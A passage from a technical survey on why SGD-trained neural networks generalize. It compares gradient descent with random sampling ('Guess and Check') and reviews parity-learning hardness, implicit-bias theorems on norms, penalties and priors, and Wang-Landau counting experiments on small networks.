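In a related experiment, each input was a group of $k$ images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Once $k$ was large enough, networks trained on this label alone made no progress, even over 20,000 iterations. Networks that also received the slope of every line did much better with only 2,500 iterations. The architecture could express the answer in both cases, but the gradient from the parity label alone contained too little information.

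The variance bound averages over targets, so a network could still suit one particular parity. But if the random start treats all input bits alike, parities over the same number of bits are equally hard. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) uses this symmetry to extend the average failure to any typical parity. This argument doesn't cover the product of all 50 bits, because it is the only parity of its size, though it is no easier for gradient methods in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses this case for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

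### Statistical queries and their exceptions

A statistical-query learner gets information about the data only through averages, each of which may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. No efficient learner of this kind can learn parities. Gaussian elimination can, because it uses each example exactly, but for the same reason it tolerates almost no noise.

A gradient is an average over examples, so researchers often use statistical-query bounds to predict what SGD can learn. Those bounds assume that the learner sees only noisy averages over the whole distribution, but SGD averages over small batches, which can reveal more. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size $b$ and the rounding precision $\rho$ of the gradients. If $b<1/(8\rho)$, SGD on a suitable model can imitate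 any algorithm that learns from examples. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$ for $n$ input bits, it can do no more than a statistical-query learner. With gradients rounded to multiples of $2^{-10}$, the first range covers batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the second starts above a million.

Abbe and Sandon had already built such a model for batches of one example. Its starting weights don't depend on the target, but they are far from random. They make SGD store the examples in the network and then run another algorithm on them, such as Gaussian elimination, which can learn parities. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call this architecture extremely unnatural. It still rules out any theorem that SGD fails on parities for every network and every set of starting weights.

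Statistical-query bounds can also overstate the difficulty of simpler problems. Barzilai and Shamir consider a target that copies one of $d$ random input bits. With a million bits, 30 examples are enough to identify the copied bit with an error probability of about 0.001, and SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network needs only on the order of $\log d$ iterations. Yet they prove that a statistical-query learner whose queries return vectors, as a gradient does, needs at least $\tfrac12\tau^2 d$ queries, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. For a million bits and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 5,000 queries. The model allows an error that cancels the weak signal in the one relevant coordinate, which real sampling noise is very unlikely to do.

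Two further cases come from earlier work. For estimating the mean of random $d\times d$ matrices, the statistical-query bound suggests a number of examples polynomial in $d$, although about $\log d$ are enough. For finding a hidden direction in noisy matrices, it suggests $d^2$ examples when $d$ are enough. All these errors make gradient methods look worse than they are, so a claim that ordinary SGD fails to find a function needs a proof about SGD itself.

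### A proof for ordinary SGD

Barzilai and Shamir gave such a proof for periodic targets. A parity is a periodic function of the sum of the chosen bits, and the gradient problem extends to other functions of this kind. For targets $\psi(v\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ is periodic and $v$ is an unknown vector of length $r$, Shamir had earlier proved that the variance of the gradient across targets shrinks exponentially in $r$ and $d$ for a broad range of smooth input distributions.

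The new theorem concerns the target $\sin(u\cdot x)$, where the inputs are $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors and $u$ has length $\sqrt d$. SGD trains a two-layer network from ordinary random starting weights, using one fresh example per step and no added noise. If $d$ is large enough and the width is at most polynomial in $d$, then with high probability the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for $\exp(d^{1/3})$ steps. The proof uses no unproven assumptions from complexity theory.

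At a random start, the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between a hidden unit's weight vector and $u$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. For a single unit, the size of the expected gradient is at most

$$(1+\sqrt d)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac d2\,(1-\rho^2)\Big).$$

With $d=100$ and $\rho=0.1$, this is about $3\times10^{-21}$. The random variation between examples is much larger, so the weight vector moves almost like a random walk with no preferred direction, and its cosine with $u$ stays near $1/\sqrt d$. The difficult part of the proof is that the steps aren't independent, because the noise depends on the current weights and on earlier examples.

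The network fails even with a sine activation, although a single unit with the right weights would then match the target exactly. For $d=10{,}000$, $\exp(d^{1/3})$ is about two billion steps, but the theorem gives no threshold for how large $d$ must be. It also assumes a learning rate of at most $1/d$, fixed output weights and a loss that falls as the correlation between the output and the target rises.

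The same method proves that ordinary SGD needs about $d^{s-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for single-index targets with $s\ge2$. Earlier lower bounds covered modified versions of SGD or relied on statistical queries.

### Few examples can still require an enormous search

The posterior can favour a function that is extremely hard to find. For a function $f$ with prior mass $P(f)$, the bound on the number of training examples Guess and Check needs grows only with $\ln(1/P(f))$, while the search can take about $1/P(f)$ draws. Halving the prior mass doubles the expected number of draws, but at an error rate of 10% it adds only about seven examples to the bound. Buzaglo and colleagues note that choosing the data-fitting function with the largest prior mass needs about as few examples, so the saving comes from the prior rather than from random sampling.

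For parities over any subset of 50 bits, the requirements compare as follows.

| Method | Examples | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check in the subset model | about 60 | about $10^{15}$ draws |
| Gaussian elimination | about 60 | about 150,000 bit operations |
| Estimating the gradient precisely enough to see the target | about $10^{15}$ | a gradient for every example |

The subset model makes the counting easy, but the sampler also needs few examples in an ordinary ReLU network. Suppose the network has 50 inputs and 500 hidden units, the proportions that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, and each weight is a random integer from $-64$ to 63. Fifty hidden units are enough to compute any parity. Setting their weights and switching off the other units fixes at most 3,051 weights, so every parity has a prior mass of at least $10^{-6430}$. By the bound, about 148,000 examples are enough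 for 90% accuracy with 90% confidence. That is a tiny fraction of the $10^{15}$ possible inputs, but the sampler could need up to $10^{6430}$ draws to find a network that fits the examples.

A similar calculation applies to the sine target. In a network with one sine unit and the usual starting distribution, the weight vector has a length of about 1. The target's vector is much longer, so the prior mass close to it is only about $e^{-d^2/2}$. If Guess and Check accepts any draw whose outputs are close to the labels, it should still need only on the order of $d^2$ examples. The theorem shows that SGD needs more than any fixed power of $d$.

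Sampling can even need less computation than gradient descent if the architecture gives the target function a large prior mass. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied Guess and Check to the parity of sequences of 500 to 600 bits, using small recurrent networks that read one bit at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Such a network only has to switch between two internal states whenever it reads a particular bit value, so a few suitable weights solve the task at any length. Random guessing took about 2,900 draws on average to fit 100 training sequences, and the resulting networks classified every test sequence correctly.

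Gradient training struggles with this task because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through hundreds of steps. But Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took the figures for competing methods from other papers, which used shorter sequences and different stopping rules. An unsigned replication, cybertronai's *rs-parity*, also solved the task at length 500 from all ten random seeds, with a median of about 12,800 draws. It didn't reproduce the original paper's faster result of 250 draws for another architecture, and it didn't test gradient training. The experiments support the claim that guessing is fast here, but they don't measure its advantage over gradient descent on the same network.

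### Poor local minima and inactive units

Gradient descent can also fail when the gradient carries useful information. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained networks to match a sum of $k$ ReLU units with orthogonal weight vectors. They ran gradient descent on the exact expected loss, which has no sampling noise, from 1,000 random starts for each size. The table gives the share of runs that ended near a local minimum with a loss clearly above zero.

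| Units in the target | Same number in the network | One extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With 20 units in both the target and the network, the share was 94%. No such minima were found in networks of up to 20 units when the network had two or more extra units. In the smallest case, where both have six units, five learned units each almost match one target unit. They also partly compensate for the sixth, which points away from its own target. A computer-assisted proof confirmed that genuine local minima lie next to the points where training stopped.

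Gradient descent runs that get stuck in poor local minima do not fit the target, whereas Guess and Check accepts only networks that fit. If an experiment discards unsuccessful runs, as the 2020 comparison of SGD with the posterior did, poor local minima leave fewer usable runs but do not necessarily change which fitting function is most common. A wide network may instead fit a fixed training set by memorizing the examples.

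Inactive units are another obstacle in narrow networks. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training input has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it by adjusting the unit's own weights. *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks* (2025) reports at least one such unit in eight of ten trained networks with a single hidden layer. One of the ten had two inactive units and could compute only a constant. In Guess and Check, an inactive unit in one draw has no effect on the next draw.

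## Gradient descent biases that no penalty or prior reproduces

Even when gradient descent doesn't follow a network's own posterior, a simple rule might still predict which solution it finds. The rule could be a penalty, meaning a function $R$ of the weights such that training always ends at a solution with the lowest $R$ among those that fit the data. A norm, which measures the size of the weights, is one kind of penalty. The rule could also be a different prior, chosen so that training picks functions as if it sampled from the resulting posterior. Evidence against one of these three doesn't necessarily count against the other two.

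### Where a norm works

In linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Every step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, and only the minimum-norm solution lies in that space.

Classification with the logistic loss is different because the loss has no minimum. If some weight vector classifies all the training examples correctly, making it longer always reduces the loss, so the norm grows forever and only the direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier's direction converges to that of the largest-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training example. With labels $y_n=\pm1$,

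$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\,w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. Examples near the boundary determine the direction because an example's pull on the weights falls exponentially with its margin $y_n\,w\cdot x_n$. An example with a margin of 10 pulls about 150 times less than one with a margin of 5. Convergence is slow. For almost all datasets the remaining error shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Other optimizers can favour other margins.

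*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended this to networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The paper mostly analyses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the weights, and let the normalized margin be the margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. If the direction of $\theta$ converges, its limit is the direction of a stationary point of a constrained problem, which is to minimize $\|\theta\|^2$ while keeping every example's margin at least 1.

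A stationary point may not have the largest margin, because maximizing the margin is usually a non-convex problem for networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) gives approximate versions of the result for a wider class of networks. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to mirror flows, which replace the Euclidean geometry of weight space with another.

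### A matrix problem in which every norm diverges

Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that gradient descent's bias towards low rank in matrix factorization amounts to minimizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, disproved the general idea that some norm must explain the bias. Their example is a matrix with one missing entry:

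$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every solution has determinant $-1$, so its two singular values multiply to 1, and they differ by $|x|$. At $x=0$ both are 1, which minimizes the nuclear norm. At $x=10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the matrix is close to rank one. Getting close to rank one therefore requires a large $|x|$, which also makes the norm large.

Razin and Cohen study gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices from a balanced start. The determinant of the product then never changes sign. Under common random initializations it starts positive half the time, and in those runs

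$$W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21}$$

throughout training. As the three known entries approach their targets, the right side approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $W_{11}$ has to diverge. By the time each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, $|W_{11}|$ is above $0.99^2/0.01$, or about 98. Every norm grows without bound, while the matrix approaches rank one.

Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero in the limit for depth two and an initialization proportional to the identity matrix. Their experiments showed the same behaviour at other depths. The norms diverge to infinity only if the bottom-right target is exactly zero. If it is a small nonzero number, the proven lower bound on each norm is finite but can still be far above the minimum.

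This theorem doesn't rule out other penalties, and Razin and Cohen suggest rank as a better description. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, also observe that the low-rank bias persists when the weights grow without bound. They constrain two of the factors and put the scale in a separate diagonal matrix, which gives exactly low-rank solutions in their experiments. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) suggests that the flow may favour solutions with the largest Riemannian volume, a geometric quantity that isn't a norm.

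Gradient descent doesn't always favor low rank in ReLU networks, however. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied networks with two hidden units trained on two examples. A solution with a rank-one first layer exists for almost every such dataset. But if the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart and the two target vectors are linearly independent, gradient flow from small initial weights can reach zero loss only with a first layer of rank two. Two random directions in the plane meet the angle condition half the time. Timor and colleagues also proved that the smallest-norm solutions in sufficiently deep networks have weight matrices close to rank one on average, but nobody had shown that gradient flow with squared loss finds those solutions.

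For some linear models, an explicit penalty exists even when the usual way of deriving one fails. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) consider a linear predictor with weight vector $\beta=Ww$, where both the matrix $W$ and the vector $w$ are trained. From a balanced start, $\beta$ follows the same path as a mirror flow with a geometry based on $\tfrac23\|\beta\|^{3/2}$, but at a different speed, so it doesn't follow any mirror flow in ordinary time. Vega and colleagues proved that training converges, and that for losses such as squared error it ends at the solution closest to the start in this geometry. The penalty therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the architecture.

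### A ReLU unit with no useful penalty

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ruled out every non-trivial penalty for a single ReLU unit, $\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$. Their training set has three examples and an adjustable number $\gamma\ge0$:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| $(3,-1,0)$ | 16 |
| $(4,2,0)$ | 18 |
| $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$ | 0 |

The first two examples require $w_1=5$ and $w_2=-1$. The output on the third is then zero, as required, for any $w_3\le0$. So every vector $(5,-1,s)$ with $s\le0$ fits the data for any $\gamma$. But gradient flow from zero ends at $s=0$ when $\gamma=0$, at $s\approx-0.04$ when $\gamma=1$ and at $s\approx-0.21$ when $\gamma=5$.

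The differences arise early in training. $w_2$ ends at $-1$, but it first rises to about 0.4 when $\gamma=1$. This makes the output on the third example positive, so the gradient pushes $w_3$ down. When $w_2$ falls again, the output returns to zero and the ReLU switches off, leaving $w_3$ at its new value.

Suppose training always minimized a penalty $R$. The vectors $(5,-1,0)$ and $(5,-1,-0.04)$ both fit both datasets, but training picks a different one for each dataset, so their penalties would have to be equal. Rotating the inputs rotates the solution, and scaling the labels scales it. Vardi and Shamir combine these operations to extend the equality to every pair of nonzero weight vectors. $R$ must then be constant except possibly at zero, so it can't explain why training prefers one nonzero weight vector to another.

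The Euclidean norm is still a fair approximation. Vardi and Shamir proved that for any non-decreasing activation, the weights never get farther from any solution that fits the data. If training starts at zero and reaches zero loss, the final norm is therefore at most twice the minimum. In the example with $\gamma=1$, the shift of 0.04 is less than 1% of the solution's norm. Vardi and Shamir also studied a network with one hidden ReLU unit and a trained output weight. They proved that a penalty can capture only the balance between that network's two layers, although the proof assumes a property they observed in numerical experiments. Timor and colleagues point out that these results concern penalties that work for every dataset, so a penalty that works for most datasets remains possible.

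*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses one or two ReLU units trained on more typical data, namely random inputs with many more dimensions than examples. Training starts from small weights for which every example is active. When some labels are negative, gradient descent ends at a distance of order $\sqrt{n/\|\lambda\|_1}$ from the smallest-norm solution, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the total variance of the inputs.

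The distance between the two solutions shrinks as the dimension grows, but the smallest-norm solution shrinks at the same rate, because longer inputs need smaller weights to produce the same labels. With fixed proportions of positive and negative labels, the distance therefore doesn't vanish relative to the size of the solution. Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close because the absolute distance shrinks. Here too, examples active only early in training have a lasting effect on the weights.

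### The same problem in convex optimization

Neural networks aren't necessary for this effect. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, found it in convex problems with two weights. Let $A$ be the half-line of points $(\alpha,1)$ with $\alpha\ge0$, and let

$$F(w) = \tfrac12\min_{v\in A}\,(w-v)^\top\Sigma\,(w-v), \qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

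Every point of $A$ minimizes $F$, and the one closest to the origin is $(0,1)$. But the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ make gradient descent from the origin move right as well as up at first, then straight up. With very small steps, it ends at about $(0.19,\,1)$. The simpler loss $\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$ has all the same minimizers and some others, and gradient descent on it moves straight to $(0,1)$. Any penalty that explained both results would have to give the two points equal values. That excludes strongly convex penalties, which would have lower values between them. Dauber and colleagues rotated and adjusted the construction to exclude every fixed penalty that satisfies mild conditions, such as not being constant away from zero.

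They also considered penalties tailored to the data distribution. When the number of weights is at least comparable to the number of examples, they constructed distributions for which SGD fails to minimize any strongly convex penalty with probability at least 0.1. For more general penalties, they found a distribution where so many solutions are as good as SGD's in both training loss and penalty that choosing among them arbitrarily could lead to overfitting on some convex problems. The penalty alone therefore can't explain why SGD generalizes.

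The learning rate also affects which solution gradient descent finds. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that small learning rates gave solutions with a low norm, while larger ones gave solutions where the loss has lower curvature. The paper also proved that neither low norm nor low curvature alone minimizes the generalization error in a simple regression task with diagonal linear networks.

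### A test for priors

Bayes' rule gives a way to test whether an optimizer could be sampling from any posterior at all. Conditioning on a training set $S$ leaves the relative probabilities of the functions that fit it unchanged, so if $f$ and $g$ both fit $S$ exactly,

$$\frac{P_B(f|S)}{P_B(g|S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} .$$

The right side doesn't depend on $S$, so under a fixed prior, the odds between $f$ and $g$ are the same for every training set that both functions fit. If an optimizer's odds differ between two such training sets, it doesn't sample from the posterior of any fixed prior. This constant-odds test doesn't require estimating the prior mass of any function.

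$f$ and $g$ each fit both training sets, so they agree on every example in either set. Replacing one set with the other can change the path that gradient descent takes, even though it gives no evidence about which function is right.

A linear classifier with two weights is enough to show this. It labels an input $x$ positive if $w\cdot x>0$ and negative otherwise. Take three inputs, $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,2)$ and $c=(1,-1)$. Let $f$ label all three positive, and let $g$ label $a$ and $b$ positive but $c$ negative. Suppose one training set contains only $a$ and another contains only $b$, both labeled positive. Then $f$ and $g$ each fit both training sets.

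Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the logistic loss only adds multiples of the training input to the weights. Training on $a$ gives weights along $(2,1)$, which produce a positive output on $c$, so the result is $f$. Training on $b$ gives weights along $(1,2)$, which produce a negative output on $c$, so the result is $g$. For Guess and Check with weights in a uniformly random direction, the angles between the inputs determine the probabilities.

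| Training set | Gradient descent: $f$ | Gradient descent: $g$ | Guess and Check: $f$ | Guess and Check: $g$ | Guess and Check: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| $b$ | 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Another prior could change the 40:40 odds, but it would change them equally in both rows, so no fixed prior over these classifiers reproduces gradient descent. The largest-margin rule does describe gradient descent perfectly, but it uses a stricter definition of fitting, which requires a margin of at least 1. The smallest weights that achieve this on $a$ are $(0.4,\,0.2)$, which give $b$ a margin of only 0.8. These weights don't fit both training sets under the stricter definition, so the test doesn't apply to them.

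The ReLU example also fails the test. Let $f$ have weights $(5,-1,0)$ and $g$ have weights of about $(5,-1,-0.04)$. Gradient flow always returns $f$ when $\gamma=0$ and $g$ when $\gamma=1$. With real-valued labels, Guess and Check has to accept draws that fit the labels within a tolerance. Near both solutions the output on the third example is zero, so Guess and Check accepts the same draws there for both training sets. Under any prior over the weights, the odds of landing in a small neighbourhood of $f$ rather than one of $g$ are therefore the same for both training sets. Vardi and Shamir state their theorem only for penalties, but their construction also rules out a fixed prior.

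Gradient descent on linear regression, starting from zero weights, never reverses its preference in this way. If $f$ has a smaller norm than $g$, gradient descent never returns $g$ on a dataset that both fit.

### What the test assumes

The test is valid only if both functions fit both training sets exactly. If the Bayesian model allows for label noise, a function that fits one set more closely becomes more probable given that set, so the posterior odds can legitimately change.

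The functions also need a common domain. Mingard and colleagues use a definition of a function that depends on the training inputs, so changing the training set changes what counts as one function. A valid comparison would use a single fixed list of inputs that includes both training sets and the test set.

The training recipe, including the random starts and the stopping rule, also has to stay the same. In the linear example, suppose training started from a random direction and stopped as soon as the model got the training example right. Half the runs would stop before taking a step, and those runs would be exact posterior samples. The odds could be different for runs trained much longer, even on the same dataset.

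A failed test also gives a lower bound on how far the optimizer diverges from the network's own posterior. If the optimizer's odds between $f$ and $g$ change by a factor of $c$ between the two training sets, they must differ from the prior odds by a factor of at least $\sqrt c$ on at least one set. For example, odds that move from 3:1 to 1:3 change by a factor of 9, so they differ from the prior odds by a factor of 3 or more on at least one set.

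Showing that no prior reproduces gradient descent's bias requires at least two training sets, because a prior that gave each function the probability that gradient descent finds it on one set would reproduce that set's results perfectly. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats trained weights as if they minimized the loss plus an unknown penalty, then estimates that penalty. As with priors, a penalty that fits well on one dataset may not predict the result on another.

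### Norms, penalties and priors are different claims

The theorems rule out different things. The last column of this table applies the constant-odds test to their constructions.

| Result | Norm | Any fixed penalty | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soudry and colleagues, linear classification | describes the limit | the norm is one | ruled out if fitting means only correct labels |
| Razin and Cohen, matrix completion | ruled out | open | open |
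| Vardi and Shamir, one ReLU unit | ruled out exactly, but accurate to within a factor of two | ruled out | ruled out |
| Dauber and colleagues, convex problems | ruled out | ruled out under mild conditions | ruled out over exact minimizers |

Razin and Cohen's example can't settle whether a prior could reproduce gradient descent's bias, because it has only one dataset and the weights never reach an exact solution in the runs their theorem covers. A prior could still favour nearly low-rank matrices. For example, multiplying many random matrices together tends to produce a nearly low-rank matrix.

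Showing that no penalty reproduces a bias doesn't generally show that no prior does. Guess and Check follows a prior by definition, but it can return any fitting function with positive prior mass, so a penalty that it always minimized would have to give all those functions the same value. A penalty on functions, however, is a limiting case of a prior. If there are finitely many functions and each function $f$ with penalty $R(f)$ has prior mass proportional to $e^{-R(f)/\tau}$, then the posterior concentrates on the fitting functions with the lowest penalty as $\tau$ shrinks to zero.

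## Experiments that count the networks fitting the data

The constant-odds test can show that an optimizer follows no fixed prior. To measure how far the optimizer departs from the network's own posterior, researchers need to know what random sampling would return, and Guess and Check can provide that only for tiny training sets. Someone guessing the labels of 32 images from two classes gets them all right about once in four billion attempts. For 600 images from ten classes, the chance is one in $10^{600}$. Random networks don't label images by random guessing, but the number of networks Guess and Check must try still grows exponentially with the number of images. For larger training sets, researchers have borrowed a counting method from statistical physics.

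### Guess and Check with up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) that Guess and Check reaches about the same test accuracy as SGD when there are few training examples. They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. They took the random fits' good accuracy as evidence for the volume hypothesis, the claim that the weights that generalize well fill most of the space. However, they compared only networks with similar training loss, after normalizing the weights, and they noted in slides about the work that SGD would do much better without that restriction.

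Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and Guess and Check to SGD's starting weights. The earlier experiments had started SGD from weights between $-1$ and 1. These are so large that the loss becomes tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly, so training almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to those images. From these weights, with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. From smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights didn't improve Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change how they classify images.

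Peleg and Hein also criticized how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss, because the normalized values aren't comparable across network widths. At a fixed normalized loss, Guess and Check appeared to improve with width under the original normalization and to get worse under Peleg and Hein's. Its plain average accuracy hardly changed with width, while SGD's rose.

The SGD runs made 60 passes through the data, presumably most of them after the network already fit the data. This extra training could explain some of SGD's advantage, but not all of it. After one pass, the SGD networks had normalized losses similar to those of the random fits, and they were still more accurate at the same normalized loss.

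### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The density of states $g(A,Q)$ is the number of weight settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. If each of $N$ weights is either $+1$ or $-1$, these numbers add up to $2^N$. With continuous weights, volume replaces the count. For a training set of $D$ images, the networks that fit are those with $A=D$. If all weight settings are equally likely, the posterior probability of a test score $Q$ is

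$$P_B(Q|S) = \frac{g(D,Q)}{\sum_{Q'} g(D,Q')} .$$

Only the ratios between the values of $g$ matter, so nobody has to know the total.

*An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) introduced a way to estimate these ratios. In physics, $g$ is the number of microscopic states a system has at each energy. The method uses a random walk that visits each state with probability proportional to $1/g$. For networks, call each pair $(A,Q)$ a cell. A cell containing $g$ weight settings then has a total probability proportional to $g\times 1/g = 1$, so the walk visits all cells equally often, even if one contains $10^{100}$ times as many settings as another.

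Since $g$ is unknown at the start, the algorithm learns it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 and the number of visits to 0 for every cell, and set a factor $f$ to $e\approx2.718$.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by $f$ and add one to its visits, even if the walk didn't move.
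5. When the least-visited cell has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the visits to 0 and replace $f$ with its square root.
6. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

Suppose the current estimates are 1,000 for one cell and 10 for its neighbour. The walk always accepts a move into the rarer cell, but accepts only 1% of the moves back. If it visits a cell too often, the estimate for that cell rises and the walk enters it less often. The estimates stabilise once the walk visits all cells about equally often.

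A large $f$ gives rough estimates quickly, and a smaller one refines them. Wang and Landau's longer paper, *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, states that the walk takes extremely long to reach every cell if $f$ starts too small, and that the final error is proportional to $\ln f$.

Guess and Check has to fit all the labels in one draw. The Wang-Landau walk changes only a few weights at a time and tends to move towards rare cells, so it can reach networks that fit large training sets. The walk needs the test labels, so it can be used for measurement but not as a learning method.

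*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) used the algorithm on binary networks but counted them by training loss alone, so the counts show how rare good fits are but not how well they generalize.

### Small networks for which sampling does better

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, counted networks that separate two interleaved spirals. The training set had 40 points, and the networks had at most 258 weights and biases. Zhang trained 100 networks in each setting with Adam and compared their test accuracy with the volume-weighted average over all networks at the same training loss. The trained networks classified 71% to 78% of the test points correctly, while the averages over all networks were 83% to 87%.

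*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to four tasks, using molecular dynamics simulations as well as Wang-Landau sampling. On handwritten digits, with 250 training images and a network of 362 parameters, the volume-weighted average accuracy was about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. The advantage faded at a width of 1,000. The version published in April 2026 also describes a stronger advantage in narrower networks. A later study applied the same technique to grokking.

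These are possible divergences in which training misses the better functions. One plausible reason is that gradient descent works badly in very narrow networks, where poor local minima and inactive units are common. That would also explain why the advantage shrinks as the networks get wider.

### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

Peleg and Hein found sampling worse than SGD, while Yang and colleagues found it as good or better. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains the disagreement. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

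All the weights were $+1$ or $-1$. The base network had a convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units, with 75,958 weights in total. The deeper network had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. The wider network had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

Even the base network has about $10^{22{,}866}$ possible weight settings, so Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to networks that misclassified at most five training images and whose test accuracy fell within a range of ten percentage points that included the peak. Several walkers, each on its own graphics processor, covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged networks. Each walker took about 1.5 million steps per hour, and the longest run lasted 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

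For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, uses the signs of the copies to compute the output, and applies the gradient updates to the copies. They used Adam for the updates, with either the full training set (full-batch gradient descent) or small batches (SGD).

The results for the base network on MNIST are below. The random sampling figure is the most common test accuracy among the networks that fit the data.

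| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The next table shows how many percentage points random sampling was behind in each case, with 30, 300 and 600 training images.

| Dataset and network | Behind full-batch gradient descent | Behind SGD |
|---|---|---|
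| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

The gap shrank in all twelve comparisons between 30 and 300 images, and in eight of them between 300 and 600. It grew in the other four. The largest increase was 4.3 points, for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent. The other three were about one point or less, well within the reported variation in the trained networks' accuracy.

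A gap of at least 5.4 points remained in every comparison with 600 images. Sampling with 600 images was also less accurate than either kind of training with 300, for every network on both datasets.

Some of the shrinkage could reflect rising accuracy, which leaves less room for a gap. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. So on MNIST, whether the advantage of full-batch gradient descent shrinks depends on whether one measures it as a difference in accuracy or as a ratio of test errors.

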